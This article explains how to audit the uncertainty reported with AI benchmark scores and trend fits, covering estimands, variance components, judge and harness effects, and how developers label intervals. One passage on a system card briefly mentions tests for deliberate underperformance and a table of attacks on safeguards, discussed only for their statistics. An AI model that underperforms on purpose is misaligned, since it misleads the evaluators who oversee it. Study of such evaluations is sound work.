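# Auditing the uncertainty reported with AI benchmark scores and fits

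## Scores, error bars and fit statistics in AI evaluation

An AI capability evaluation tests a model on a set of tasks and reports its performance, usually as one number. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers and governments use them to rank models and judge how fast the field is moving. Each score is an estimate, because the set of tasks is limited and a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A second evaluation would therefore give a somewhat different result. Evaluators express this uncertainty with an error bar, a range around the score. Auditing an error bar means checking whether the range is the right width for the claim that rests on it. Readers may mistake chance differences for real ones if the range is too narrow, or miss real differences if it is too wide.

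### From item results to indexes and trends

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, each a single question or task. A model attempts each item once, and each attempt is called a run. A program marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model gets 140 items right, so its average score is 70%.

Most published numbers in the field are derived from averages like this one. A ranking sorts models by their averages, and a composite index combines averages from many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale.

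A trend line runs through the results of models released at different dates. The best-known trend in AI evaluation uses the time horizon, which is the task length at which a fitted curve puts a model's chance of success at 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to complete the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updates as it measures new models, also gives horizons for 80% success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and reported that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

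Each of these steps should carry forward the uncertainty in the item results, but some of it can be lost. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding agents, fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons and extends it to estimate when models would reach a human workday, workweek, workmonth and workyear. The authors resampled the models 10,000 times to put bands around those dates. They state that the bands reflect variation across the chosen models but not the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. Readers who miss that statement will think the dates are more certain than they are.

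### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error (SE) of a score is the standard deviation that the score would show if someone repeated the whole measurement many times. For items marked 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the average and n the number of items:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 200, the standard error is √(0.21/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Four times as many items would halve it. The formula assumes that the items are independent. Clustered items, such as ten questions about the same passage, carry less information than ten unrelated questions, so the standard error should be larger.

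In large samples, a 95% confidence interval (CI) is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives about 63.6% to 76.4%. If evaluators repeated the measurement many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% therefore describes the method. It is not the probability that the true value lies between 63.6% and 76.4%, because any single interval either contains the true value or does not.

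A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value, and it can fall below the stated confidence level. Nobody knows the true value for a real benchmark, so Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova measured coverage on artificial data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They drew 100 true accuracies at random, generated 200 sets of results from each at every benchmark size they studied, computed intervals from the results, and counted how many contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the standard 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall arose even though every assumption about the items held exactly, which is not guaranteed for real benchmarks.

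### Two estimands

All of these definitions depend on repetition. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains the confidence interval by what would happen if "repeated studies were conducted in the same way". "In the same way" could mean testing the model again on the same 200 items, or it could mean testing it on 200 newly written items of the same kind. The two readings correspond to different estimands, the exact quantities that a score is meant to estimate.

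*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those. The observed 70% is a reasonable estimate of either, but the error bars differ, for reasons a made-up example shows.

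Suppose that, of the 200 items, the model always solves 120, never solves 40, and solves each of the remaining 40 half the time. It will average 140 correct. If the model is run again on the same items, only the last 40 can change its score. Each adds 0.25 to the variance of the number correct, for a total of 10. The standard deviation is therefore 3.2 items, or 1.6 percentage points, which is the standard error for benchmark accuracy.

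For generalized accuracy, the repetition draws 200 new items from the same mixture. Each new item has a 70% chance of a correct answer, counting the randomness in both the choice of item and the attempt. The number correct has a variance of 200 × 0.21 = 42 and a standard deviation of 6.5 items, so the standard error is 3.2 points. Of this variance, 10 comes from differences between runs on the same item, as before, and 32 is added by differences between items. Statisticians call these parts variance components. Since the item component can't be negative, the interval for generalized accuracy is never narrower than the interval for accuracy on the original items.

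The difference between the standard errors for the two estimands depends on the model and the items. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. A rerun reproduces the score exactly, so the correct error bar for benchmark accuracy has zero width, but the textbook formula still gives a positive width. If a model instead has a 70% chance of solving every item, the two standard errors are equal. A single run per item cannot distinguish these kinds of model, because 140 correct and 60 incorrect answers could come from a model that always solves the same 140 items or from one with a 70% chance on each.

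Repeated runs reveal the difference, and they also bring a new way to go wrong. With five runs per item there are 1,000 marks, and an analyst may be tempted to put n = 1,000 into the formula. In the made-up case the results are these:

| What the standard error describes | One run per item | Five runs per item | 95% interval with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.6 points | 0.7 points | 68.6% to 71.4% |
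| Generalized accuracy | 3.2 points | 2.9 points | 64.3% to 75.7% |
| All marks pooled as if each were a separate item | 3.2 points | 1.4 points | 67.2% to 72.8% |

The pooled figure for five runs is about twice the correct value for benchmark accuracy and about half the correct value for generalized accuracy.

Real data behave much like this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for performance on new problems and 1.96 times too wide for performance on those 99. On average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so results varied little between runs. Both factors come from one benchmark at one fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are),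 and a higher temperature would probably shift some of the variance from problems to runs.

Readers can judge whether an error bar is right only if they know which quantity it is for. In the one-run case, a standard error of 1.6 points is correct for benchmark accuracy but half of what generalized accuracy requires. A rerun-only interval, which counts variation between runs and holds the items fixed, is not a mistake in itself, but using it to support a claim about items outside the benchmark is. The choice of quantity can also change the conclusion when comparing two models. NIST's *New Report*, the post that announced the publication, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

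There is some disagreement about which estimand evaluators should want. Miller's framework treats the items as a draw from a larger population, and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of his paper, holds that the average over all possible questions is what matters. Ye argues that the target depends on the purpose. It is the fixed set when evaluators report a score on a published benchmark or compare two models on the same problems, and the population when the problems stand in for a population of tasks. Ye's approach seems better because people make both kinds of claim. But most claims that matter outside a leaderboard, such as "this model is better at programming", are about the wider population, and the rerun-only interval is too narrow for them.

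The wider interval, for generalized accuracy, assumes that the items are a random draw from the population, which can't be confirmed from the score data alone. Benchmark makers seldom draw at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a public website, and they acknowledge that treating these as a sample from a population is an idealisation.

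### Residuals, R-squared and chi-squared

Fit statistics describe how well a line or an index fits a set of scores. A residual is the observed value minus the value the fit predicts. If a trend line predicts 64% for a model that scores 70%, the residual is 6 points. Dividing the residual by the reported standard error of that data point gives the standardized residual. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the standardized residual is about 1.9.

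R-squared is the share of the spread in the data that the fit accounts for. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared distances from the overall mean. A value of 1 means the fit passes through every point. Ordinary R-squared does not use the error bars.

Chi-squared uses the error bars, since it is the sum of the squared standardized residuals. Dividing it by the degrees of freedom (the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters) gives the reduced chi-squared, which should lie near 1 when the fit and the error bars are right and the errors are independent. A value well above 1 indicates overdispersion, which is more scatter than the assumed noise allows. Either error bars that are too small or a curve of the wrong shape will produce it.

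Residuals matter to an audit because they are often the only visible evidence of error in published results. The true values are unknown, so nobody can count how many intervals missed them, but anyone with the data and the fitted curve can see how far the points scatter around it. However, an error shared by all the scores may not show up in the residuals. If an unlucky choice of items lowers every model's score by 3 points, the fitted line moves down with the scores and the residuals hardly change. The reduced chi-squared can therefore stay at 1 even when the shared error is large.

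### Uncertainty and validity

The uncertainty discussed so far is how much a result might change if the evaluation were repeated. Whether the benchmark measures the ability its name suggests is a separate question. Bean and colleagues call this construct validity, the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. Their example is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. Adding ten thousand problems in the same style would reduce the standard error almost to zero without fixing this problem.

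The time horizon has problems of both uncertainty and validity. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limitations by one of its main authors, gives the model Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computed the interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the statistic each time. More long tasks would help reduce this uncertainty. The note also warns that the horizon is not the length of time a model can work on its own, and that horizons on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times lower than on software tasks. A narrower interval would not remove these limits on what the number means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also treats the two problems separately, with improved estimates for 26 AI systems and diagnostic plots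 for construct validity.

An audit of error bars checks only uncertainty, so a benchmark can pass it and still measure the wrong thing. Whether an issue is one of uncertainty or validity depends on the estimand. If the claim is about AIME-style competition problems, chance in which problems appeared is a source of uncertainty. If the claim is about arithmetic in general, the use of easy numbers is a validity problem.

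### How often papers report uncertainty, and the order of an audit

Bean and colleagues also found that 16.0% of the 445 papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) repeats this figure as a description of current practice and adds that widely used evaluation tools such as promptfoo offer no measure of uncertainty. The reviewers read papers that introduced new or substantially modified benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, so the figure excludes later work and reports that AI companies publish without peer review. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and where a second reviewer checked a sample, agreement across all the questions was only moderate. The finding that most benchmark papers reported no uncertainty is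 reliable, but the exact percentage and its relevance to 2026 are less certain. Being counted in the 16% also doesn't show that a paper's error bars were correct.

When a score has an error bar, the auditor checks it in a fixed order, because each step uses the result of the one before. The auditor first identifies the estimand and the sources of variation that the error bar covers, since the error bar can't be judged without them. The auditor then recomputes the standard error, from item-level results if the evaluators have released them, and uses it to check which claimed differences between models are still supported. If the scores feed an index or a trend, the residuals provide a further test, though shared errors limit what it can show. If the error bar fails, the auditor corrects it with a method suited to the source of the missing variation. Finally, the auditor reports the corrected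 interval with its estimand, the number of items and runs, and the method, so that someone else can repeat the check.

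## Which sources of variation a reported error bar covers

Evaluators compute an error bar from the spread of results, for example across items or repeated runs. It therefore does not cover uncertainty from anything that stayed the same during the measurement. An auditor starts by listing what varied and comparing that list with the claim. If the evaluators used only one prompt, no calculation on their results can show how much the score would change with another.

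### What can vary

Every evaluation score depends on the choice of items and the randomness of each run. With one run per item, the usual standard error formula covers both. The other sources of variation usually stay fixed during an evaluation, and most error bars omit them.

Prompt wording is one source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy among identical models. In Messing's own test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Because the effect varies so much, evaluators cannot assume that wording hardly matters on their task without trying several wordings.

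An agent's score also depends on its harness, the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and feeds results back to it. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, reports that switching harnesses with the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger time budget for each task closed the gap, so the slower harness had lost points mostly by running out of time. Hardware can affect scores too. Anthropic ran agents on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, with 10 attempts at each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

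Many benchmarks use a judge, a language model that grades the answers. A different judge might give a different score, and every judge makes systematic errors that repeating the evaluation does not remove. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the formula for the score that such a judge produces. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, the judge will pass 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% of its answers. More items would only narrow the interval around 66%. Evaluators can correct the score with a set of human-labelled answers, but the interval must then also include the uncertainty from that set's limited size.

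Human raters differ from one another just as judges do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model, reports that raters found GPT-5's answers safer than those of an earlier model in 65.1% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. An interval that narrow would ordinarily take about 4,450 independent comparisons, but only 25 people did the rating. If this percentage varied from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of raters would add a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points, widening the interval from ±1.4 to about ±4 points. OpenAI says it normalised the ratings by conversation and user, but doesn't say whether the interval accounts for the choice of raters.

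### What developers and benchmark makers report

Many scores have no error bar. Messing lists the agent benchmarks SWE-bench and Tau-bench among those published without one. When there is an error bar, readers often can't tell what it represents. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo found that Scale AI printed its averages with an unlabelled "±" and called it only a "range" on the full leaderboard. Epoch AI's interactive chart labelled its bars as standard errors in only two of its views.

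The most common error bar in Arawjo's examples extends one standard error to each side of the score. Even if it covers every relevant source of variation, such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time in large samples, so an auditor has to roughly double it to get a 95% interval. Arawjo found only one report with clearly labelled 95% intervals, METR's page on time horizons, but his search was informal. OpenAI's system cards also contain labelled 95% intervals, so the practice is less rare than he suggests.

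Anthropic labeled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that these could be standard errors or confidence intervals of any level. For an audit, the words "within problems" matter more, because they mean that Anthropic resampled attempts at the same problems. Whatever their level, the error bars therefore cover only the variation from rerunning those problems.

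OpenAI used the same approach for the capability evaluations in the GPT-5 card and described it more fully. The score was pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts. OpenAI computed the 95% interval with a bootstrap that resampled the recorded attempts at each problem. It warns that this can produce "overly tight confidence intervals" because the method captures randomness between attempts at the same problem but not all the variation between problems.

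OpenAI's warning is right, but it applies to large datasets as well as the very small ones OpenAI mentions. In the earlier made-up benchmark of 200 items, the standard error was 1.6 points for reruns and 3.2 points for new items. With 2,000 items from the same mixture, these would be 0.5 and 1.0 points. At either size, an error bar that covers only reruns is half as wide as it needs to be to cover new items, though the shortfall in points is smaller for the larger dataset.

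OpenAI also mentions pass rates near 0% or 100% with few attempts, where the method underestimates even the variation between reruns. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it on all four attempts. Resampling four successes always gives four successes, so the problem adds nothing to the width of the interval, although a fifth attempt could fail. On average, resampling four attempts recovers three-quarters of the true variance between runs, which makes the standard error about 13% too small.

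Other benchmarks also report error bars that cover only variation between reruns, but they calculate them differently. According to Messing, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and PaperBench (replication of research papers) report the standard error across replicates, which are repeated runs of the evaluation on the same items. The evaluation company Vals.ai does something similar. If three passes through a benchmark score 16%, 17% and 18%, their standard deviation is 1 point and the standard error of their average is 0.6 points. This standard error doesn't measure how much the score would change with other competitions or papers.

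The GPT-5 card uses another convention for results from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. SecureBio ran each test ten times and reported the mean plus or minus the standard deviation of the ten scores. GPT-5 scored 41.4 ± 1.7% on a virology test. The 1.7 describes how much the score varies from one pass to another. Counting only variation between reruns of the same questions, the standard error of the ten-pass average is 1.7/√10, or 0.5 points, about a third of the published figure. For new questions of the same kind, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, somewhat more than the published figure, if the test had 322 independent questions, the number in the virology set that OpenAI used a year later.

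OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports several kinds of interval. The opening of its capabilities assessment lacks a paragraph on resampling like the one in the GPT-5 card, so that description may no longer apply. A table of attacks on the model's safeguards has brackets labelled as 95% confidence intervals, with no method stated beside them. The card also gives a bootstrap interval for a time horizon measured by the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluation body.

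For two tests of deliberate underperformance, OpenAI says it used the Wilson interval, a formula for percentages that works better than the usual one near 0% and 100%. One of these tests used 50 tasks with three samples per task, but OpenAI doesn't state in the caption whether the sample size, n, was 50 or 150. For a rate of 50% over all the tasks, the interval would be ±13.4 points with n = 50 and ±7.9 points with n = 150. Using n = 150 treats three attempts at the same task as three separate tasks. An auditor therefore needs to know what OpenAI counted as well as which formula it used.

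Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena report intervals that account for the sampling of items. None of the ten measured how much of the variance came from prompts, temperature or interactions between sources of variation.

### Total evaluation error

Messing's total evaluation error framework is a method for measuring these omitted parts. It is named after "total survey error", the survey-research principle that every stage of a poll can add error. Its statistics come from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to separate, for example, the effect of a strict examiner from the effect of a hard question.

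The framework uses a mixed model, a regression in which some effects are treated as random draws from a population. It writes each single result as a sum:

result = overall mean + item + prompt + temperature + judge + interactions between pairs of these + leftover error + run noise

The judge term is a judge's average leniency. An item-by-judge interaction is a judge's extra leniency on one item, as when two judges score most answers alike but differ on a borderline refusal. The leftover error is specific to one combination of item, prompt, temperature and judge. Run noise is the variation between runs when that combination is fixed. In a benchmark with an answer key and no judge, the model under test takes the judge's place in the equation. For agents, Messing counts different harnesses as different prompts.

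To estimate the size of each term, evaluators run a small pilot in which they combine the items with several prompts and several judges. The software can then separate an item that is hard under every judge from a judge who is strict on every item. The result is a variance component for each source, written σ² below. For a score averaged over N items, V prompts, M judges and R runs of each combination, the variance is:

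Var(score) = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(VM) + σ²(leftover)/(NVM) + σ²(run)/(NVMR)

Messing's own version has two more terms for interactions with temperature, one divided by N and one by V. The square root of the total is the standard error.

Each component is divided by the number of times the evaluators sampled it independently. A judge who is 3 points too lenient on average remains so whether the benchmark has 200 items or 20,000, so σ²(judge) is divided by M alone. The prompt and prompt-by-judge terms don't contain N either. As the benchmark grows, the other terms shrink towards zero, leaving these three.

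Suppose an evaluation uses one prompt and one judge. The standard deviation of the results is 48 points across items, 1.5 points across prompts, 3 points across judges, and 1 point for the prompt-by-judge interaction. The last three combine to √(1.5² + 3² + 1²) = 3.5 points, which an ordinary error bar leaves out because it reflects only the variation across items.

| Items | Ordinary standard error | Standard error with prompt and judge included | How often the ordinary 95% interval contains the true value |
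|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.4 points | 4.9 points | 83% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points | 43% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | 3.5 points | 15% |

The true value here is the average over all the prompts and judges the evaluators might have used. As the number of items grows, the ordinary interval narrows around the score that one judge gives with one prompt, so it becomes more likely to exclude that average.

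### Results on AILuminate, MMLU and Chatbot Arena

Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons in which a judge decides whether a model's answers are safe. He collected four models' answers to 36 of its prompts and dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a prompt with one model's answer. Three judges graded them, with up to five wordings of the grading prompt and eight runs.

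Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the item-by-judge interaction another 16.7%. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and the prompt-by-judge interaction 12.4%. Run noise contributed less than 0.5%, so rerunning the same judge would have barely reduced the variance. About 94% of the answers were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mostly on the rest.

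The same components predict the standard error of other designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with all five prompts and eight runs, would cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduce the standard error by only a further 5%.

The 43.8% is estimated from only three judges, which is a weak basis for generalizing to other judges. If the three were random draws from a normal population, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges would run from about half to six times the estimate. Messing checked the result by leaving out one judge at a time, and the combined share of the three judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83%. That check rules out a single odd judge as the explanation, but it doesn't show how a fourth judge would score. The 141 answers are also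 clustered because they respond to only 36 prompts, and treating them as independent would tend to understate the share that comes from items.

MMLU gave nearly the opposite result. It is scored against an answer key, so no variance came from a judge. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and the prompt terms together for 2.7%. Adding items is the best way to reduce error in such a case. Messing found that using the budget to run each item three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the framework's advice, which was to use new items until they ran out and only then vary the prompt.

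The small prompt share depends on which prompts were included. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because it changed the answer format. Many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, since a prompt that disrupts marking does not test the same ability. But the variance component for prompts then covers only the prompts that somebody judged acceptable, so an auditor needs to see which ones those were.

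The clearest evidence on coverage comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Messing had three judges grade 4,676 of these matches with five prompt wordings each. He drew samples of different sizes and computed ordinary 95% intervals using one judge and one prompt wording. These intervals performed reasonably well at 100 matches, but at 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time, while the intervals from his framework stayed at or above 95%.

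The "true value" in this experiment was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. The 78% therefore reflects how far one combination can differ from that average, not from human opinion. In a separate comparison with the human votes, Messing found that averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers on a scale of 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

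### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0 of the benchmark, which has 89 tasks that an agent must complete through a command line. According to the UK government's documentation page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, leaderboard runs repeat the benchmark five times and report the average pass rate as the final score. Messing reports that both the leaderboard and the paper estimate error from the spread of trials within each task. The published intervals therefore cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks.

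One reanalysis covered 22,198 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. When the models are ranked under one common harness, the published intervals separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs, while the intervals from the reanalysis's framework separate none.

Unlike the published intervals, the wider ones include variation from the choice of tasks and from the harness. Messing estimated that scores vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points depending on how well a model suits a particular harness. Each model has its own deviation, so this source alone gives the gap between two models a standard error of √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points. A gap would have to exceed 9.7 points to be distinguishable from this variation, however many tasks or reruns the benchmark had.

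Whether the error bar should include harness variance depends on the claim. An interval over tasks is enough for someone who will use the models in the leaderboard's own harness. Someone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of models in general also needs to include the harness variance. Most readers probably read it this way, and for them the count of four separated pairs is too high.

The 3.5 points should also be treated with some caution. If a complete run has 5 × 89 = 445 trials, the data amount to about 50 complete runs for 102 possible pairings of model and harness, so many pairings were probably missing. A single standard deviation also describes extreme cases poorly. If harness effects followed a normal distribution with that spread, the 29.9-point drop in *Benchmarks as Software* would be almost impossible. The discrepancy may be partly because the 3.5 points exclude any harm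 a harness does equally to every model, and partly because of time limits, which Messing's matching of settings was meant to hold constant.

Changes to the tasks are another source of variation that no interval on the leaderboard covers. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, with little change in the ranking. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since released version 4.0, for which they removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. An interval computed only from reruns applies to one version of the tasks, so the same model's score on a later version may fall outside it.

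### Limits of the framework

Messing's intervals can also be too wide when a claim concerns only the panel of judges that did the grading. He treats judges as deliberate choices and not as a random sample, but his formula still includes a term for how the score might change with other judges, which is irrelevant to such a claim. In his simulations of this case, the 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time. For a fixed panel, he recommends holding judges and prompts constant and resampling the items.

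The framework also lacks an interaction between the judge and the model under test, a more serious gap for anyone comparing models. If a judge favours one model's answers, the differences between scores change, whereas equal leniency towards all models shifts their scores together. Fiedler found a strong example in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On an index where 1 means perfect grading and 0 means no better than chance, one judge scored about 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

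Messing himself notes other limits. His main demonstrations use English tasks and models reached through commercial interfaces, and include no ambiguous tasks that call for open-ended reasoning. The estimates depend on which prompts and judges the pilot uses. Like any audit of error bars, the framework does not test validity.

He also discloses that MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid his salary for the work, that he has financial interests in several AI-related companies, and that he has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. His advice to use several judges matches the design of AILuminate's first version, which used a panel of judges. None of this affects the formula's arithmetic, but other groups have yet to show that judges dominate the variance on other safety benchmarks.

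### Translating the label

The table gives the narrowest reading that each description supports. Developers can also try many configurations and publish the best score, and none of these intervals accounts for this selection.

| Description in the report | Example | What the bar covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error bar | SWE-bench, Tau-bench | Nothing | Every source |
| "±" or "range" without a label | Scale AI | Unknown | Unknown until the developer explains it |
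| Plus or minus one standard error | Several developers in Arawjo's post | Whatever spread went into it, at about 68% confidence | Whatever stayed fixed |
| Bootstrap within problems, or resampled attempts per problem | Anthropic; OpenAI for GPT-5 | Runs on the same items | Items, prompts, harness, judge |
| Standard error across replicates | MLE-bench, PaperBench | Repeats of the evaluation on the same items | Items, prompts, harness, judge |
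| Standard deviation across runs | SecureBio | Differences between single passes | Items; also overstates the rerun error of the average |
| Spread of trials within each task | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Runs on the same tasks | Tasks, harness, changes of version |
| Wilson interval with several samples per item | OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra | Items and runs, if n is the number of items | Prompts and judge; part of the item variation if n is the number of samples |
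| "95% confidence interval" with no method | OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra | Unknown sources, at a known confidence level | Unknown until the developer explains it |
| Interval for sampled items or matches | AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena | Items, and runs in so far as each item was run | Prompts, judge or choice of raters |
| Total evaluation error | Messing | Items, runs, and the prompts and judges in the pilot | Bias that all judges share, and favouritism towards one model |

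## Recomputing the error bar of an average score

An auditor can usually recompute a standard error in a few lines of code if the evaluators have released item-level results. These results form a table with one row per item and one column per run, ideally with another column showing which items share a source. The right method depends on the number of runs, whether the items come in groups, and how many items or groups there are.

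### Item averages

For generalized accuracy, the auditor first averages the runs of each item, so that every item has a single number between 0 and 1. The standard error is the standard deviation of those n numbers divided by √n:

SE = √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

Here sᵢ is the average for item i and s̄ is the overall score. Miller recommends this formula for independent items. With one run per item, marked 0 or 1, it gives nearly the same result as √(p(1 − p)/n). Averaging within items first prevents the mistake of counting 200 items with five runs each as 1,000 items.

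A bootstrap gives nearly the same answer if it resamples whole items. The job site Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) recommends drawing items with replacement, keeping all the runs of each item drawn, and taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recomputed scores. OpenAI's bootstrap for GPT-5 instead kept the items fixed and resampled the attempts. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, but it is useful for a metric that has no simple formula.

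### When more runs stop helping

The variance of the score has two parts:

Var(score) = between/n + within/(nK)

"Between" is the variance of the items' true success rates, "within" is the average variance of a single run around its item's success rate, and K is the number of runs per item. Only the within-item part shrinks as K grows.

The auditor estimates the within-item part by computing sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) × K/(K − 1) for each item and averaging the results. An item solved in three of five runs contributes 0.24 × 5/4 = 0.30, and an item always or never solved contributes 0. The variance of the item averages equals the between-item part plus within/K, so subtracting within/K from that variance gives the between-item part. The standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(within/(nK)).

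All of this requires at least two runs per item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by language models, uses three for that reason.

The table shows the standard error for generalized accuracy with 200 items. One column uses the made-up benchmark from the opening section, in which most items were either always or never solved. The other uses an example from Miller in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

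| Runs per item | Mostly all-or-nothing items (between 0.16, within 0.05) | Evenly spread success rates (between 0.083, within 0.167) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |

Running each item ten times instead of once reduces the standard error by 11% in one case and 37% in the other, but takes ten times the compute. By Miller's rule, further runs have little effect once the within-item variance divided by K, the number of runs per item, is much smaller than the between-item variance.

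With a fixed total of nK attempts, the within-item term is the same however evaluators divide them between items and reruns. New items are therefore always a better use of attempts than reruns for estimating generalized accuracy. On the mostly all-or-nothing benchmark, 1,000 attempts give a standard error of 1.4 points with 1,000 items and 2.9 points with 200 items run five times each. Reruns make sense when suitable new items don't exist or cost much more than another attempt.

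Evaluators can sometimes remove the within-item part. On a multiple-choice test that the model answers without reasoning first, they can record the probability it gives to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. Miller recommends this but warns against lowering the temperature to get the same effect. Suppose that success rates on true/false questions are evenly spread from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. The between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, the previous total of the two parts. A single run is therefore no more precise, and reruns can no longer improve precision. The score itself may also change. If success rates are instead spread evenly from one third to 1, the model's average score is 67% before the change and 75% at temperature zero.

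### Clustered items

The formulas above are too optimistic for clustered items. On a reading test, for example, a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. For such tests Miller uses the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. It can be written as:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations from s̄)²)

The ordinary formula squares each question's deviation from the average score and then adds the squares, while the clustered formula adds the deviations within each group before squaring. If the overall score is 70% and a model gets all five questions in a group right, each deviation is 0.3. The group contributes 1.5² = 2.25 to the clustered sum and 5 × 0.3² = 0.45 to the ordinary one. In a group with three right and two wrong, the deviations nearly cancel, so it contributes 0.25 instead of 1.25. The clustered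 standard error is larger when the model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together.

Suppose the 200 items form 40 groups of five, accuracy is 70%, and the correlation between two results in the same group is 0.5. This correlation would arise if the model's success rate varied between groups with a standard deviation of 32 points. Each result has a variance of 0.21, and each pair within a group has a covariance of 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105. A group has five results and 20 ordered pairs, so its total has a variance of 5 × 0.21 + 20 × 0.105 = 3.15. The total for all 40 groups has a variance of 40 × 3.15 = 126, so the standard error of the accuracy is √126/200, or 5.6 points. The ordinary formula gives 3.2 points. Accounting for the groups widens the 95% interval from 63.6%–76.4% to 59%–81%.

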